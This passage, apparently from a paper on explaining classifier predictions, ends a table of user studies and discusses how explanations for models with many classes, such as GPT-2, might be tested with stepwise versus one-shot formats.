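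| Wan and colleagues | 10 | 3 images, 10 classes or 2 explanations | Error detection, reliance and preference |
| Yin and Neubig | 50,257 | 2 | Predicting the model |

Only Yin and Neubig studied a model with thousands of classes, and they reduced the task to two words before the students saw it. Their result is evidence about explaining a given pair of words. It doesn't show that people could find the right pair themselves, or that a few pairs would be enough for them to understand GPT-2's whole prediction accurately.

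Stepwise explanations have had no comparable test. The news example needed three steps, while a balanced tree for 1,000 classes needs about ten, each with groups to name and evidence to read. With that many classes, the steps could become more valuable or too tiring to follow. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to stepwise or one-shot explanations of the same predictions, with the predicted class visible in both.
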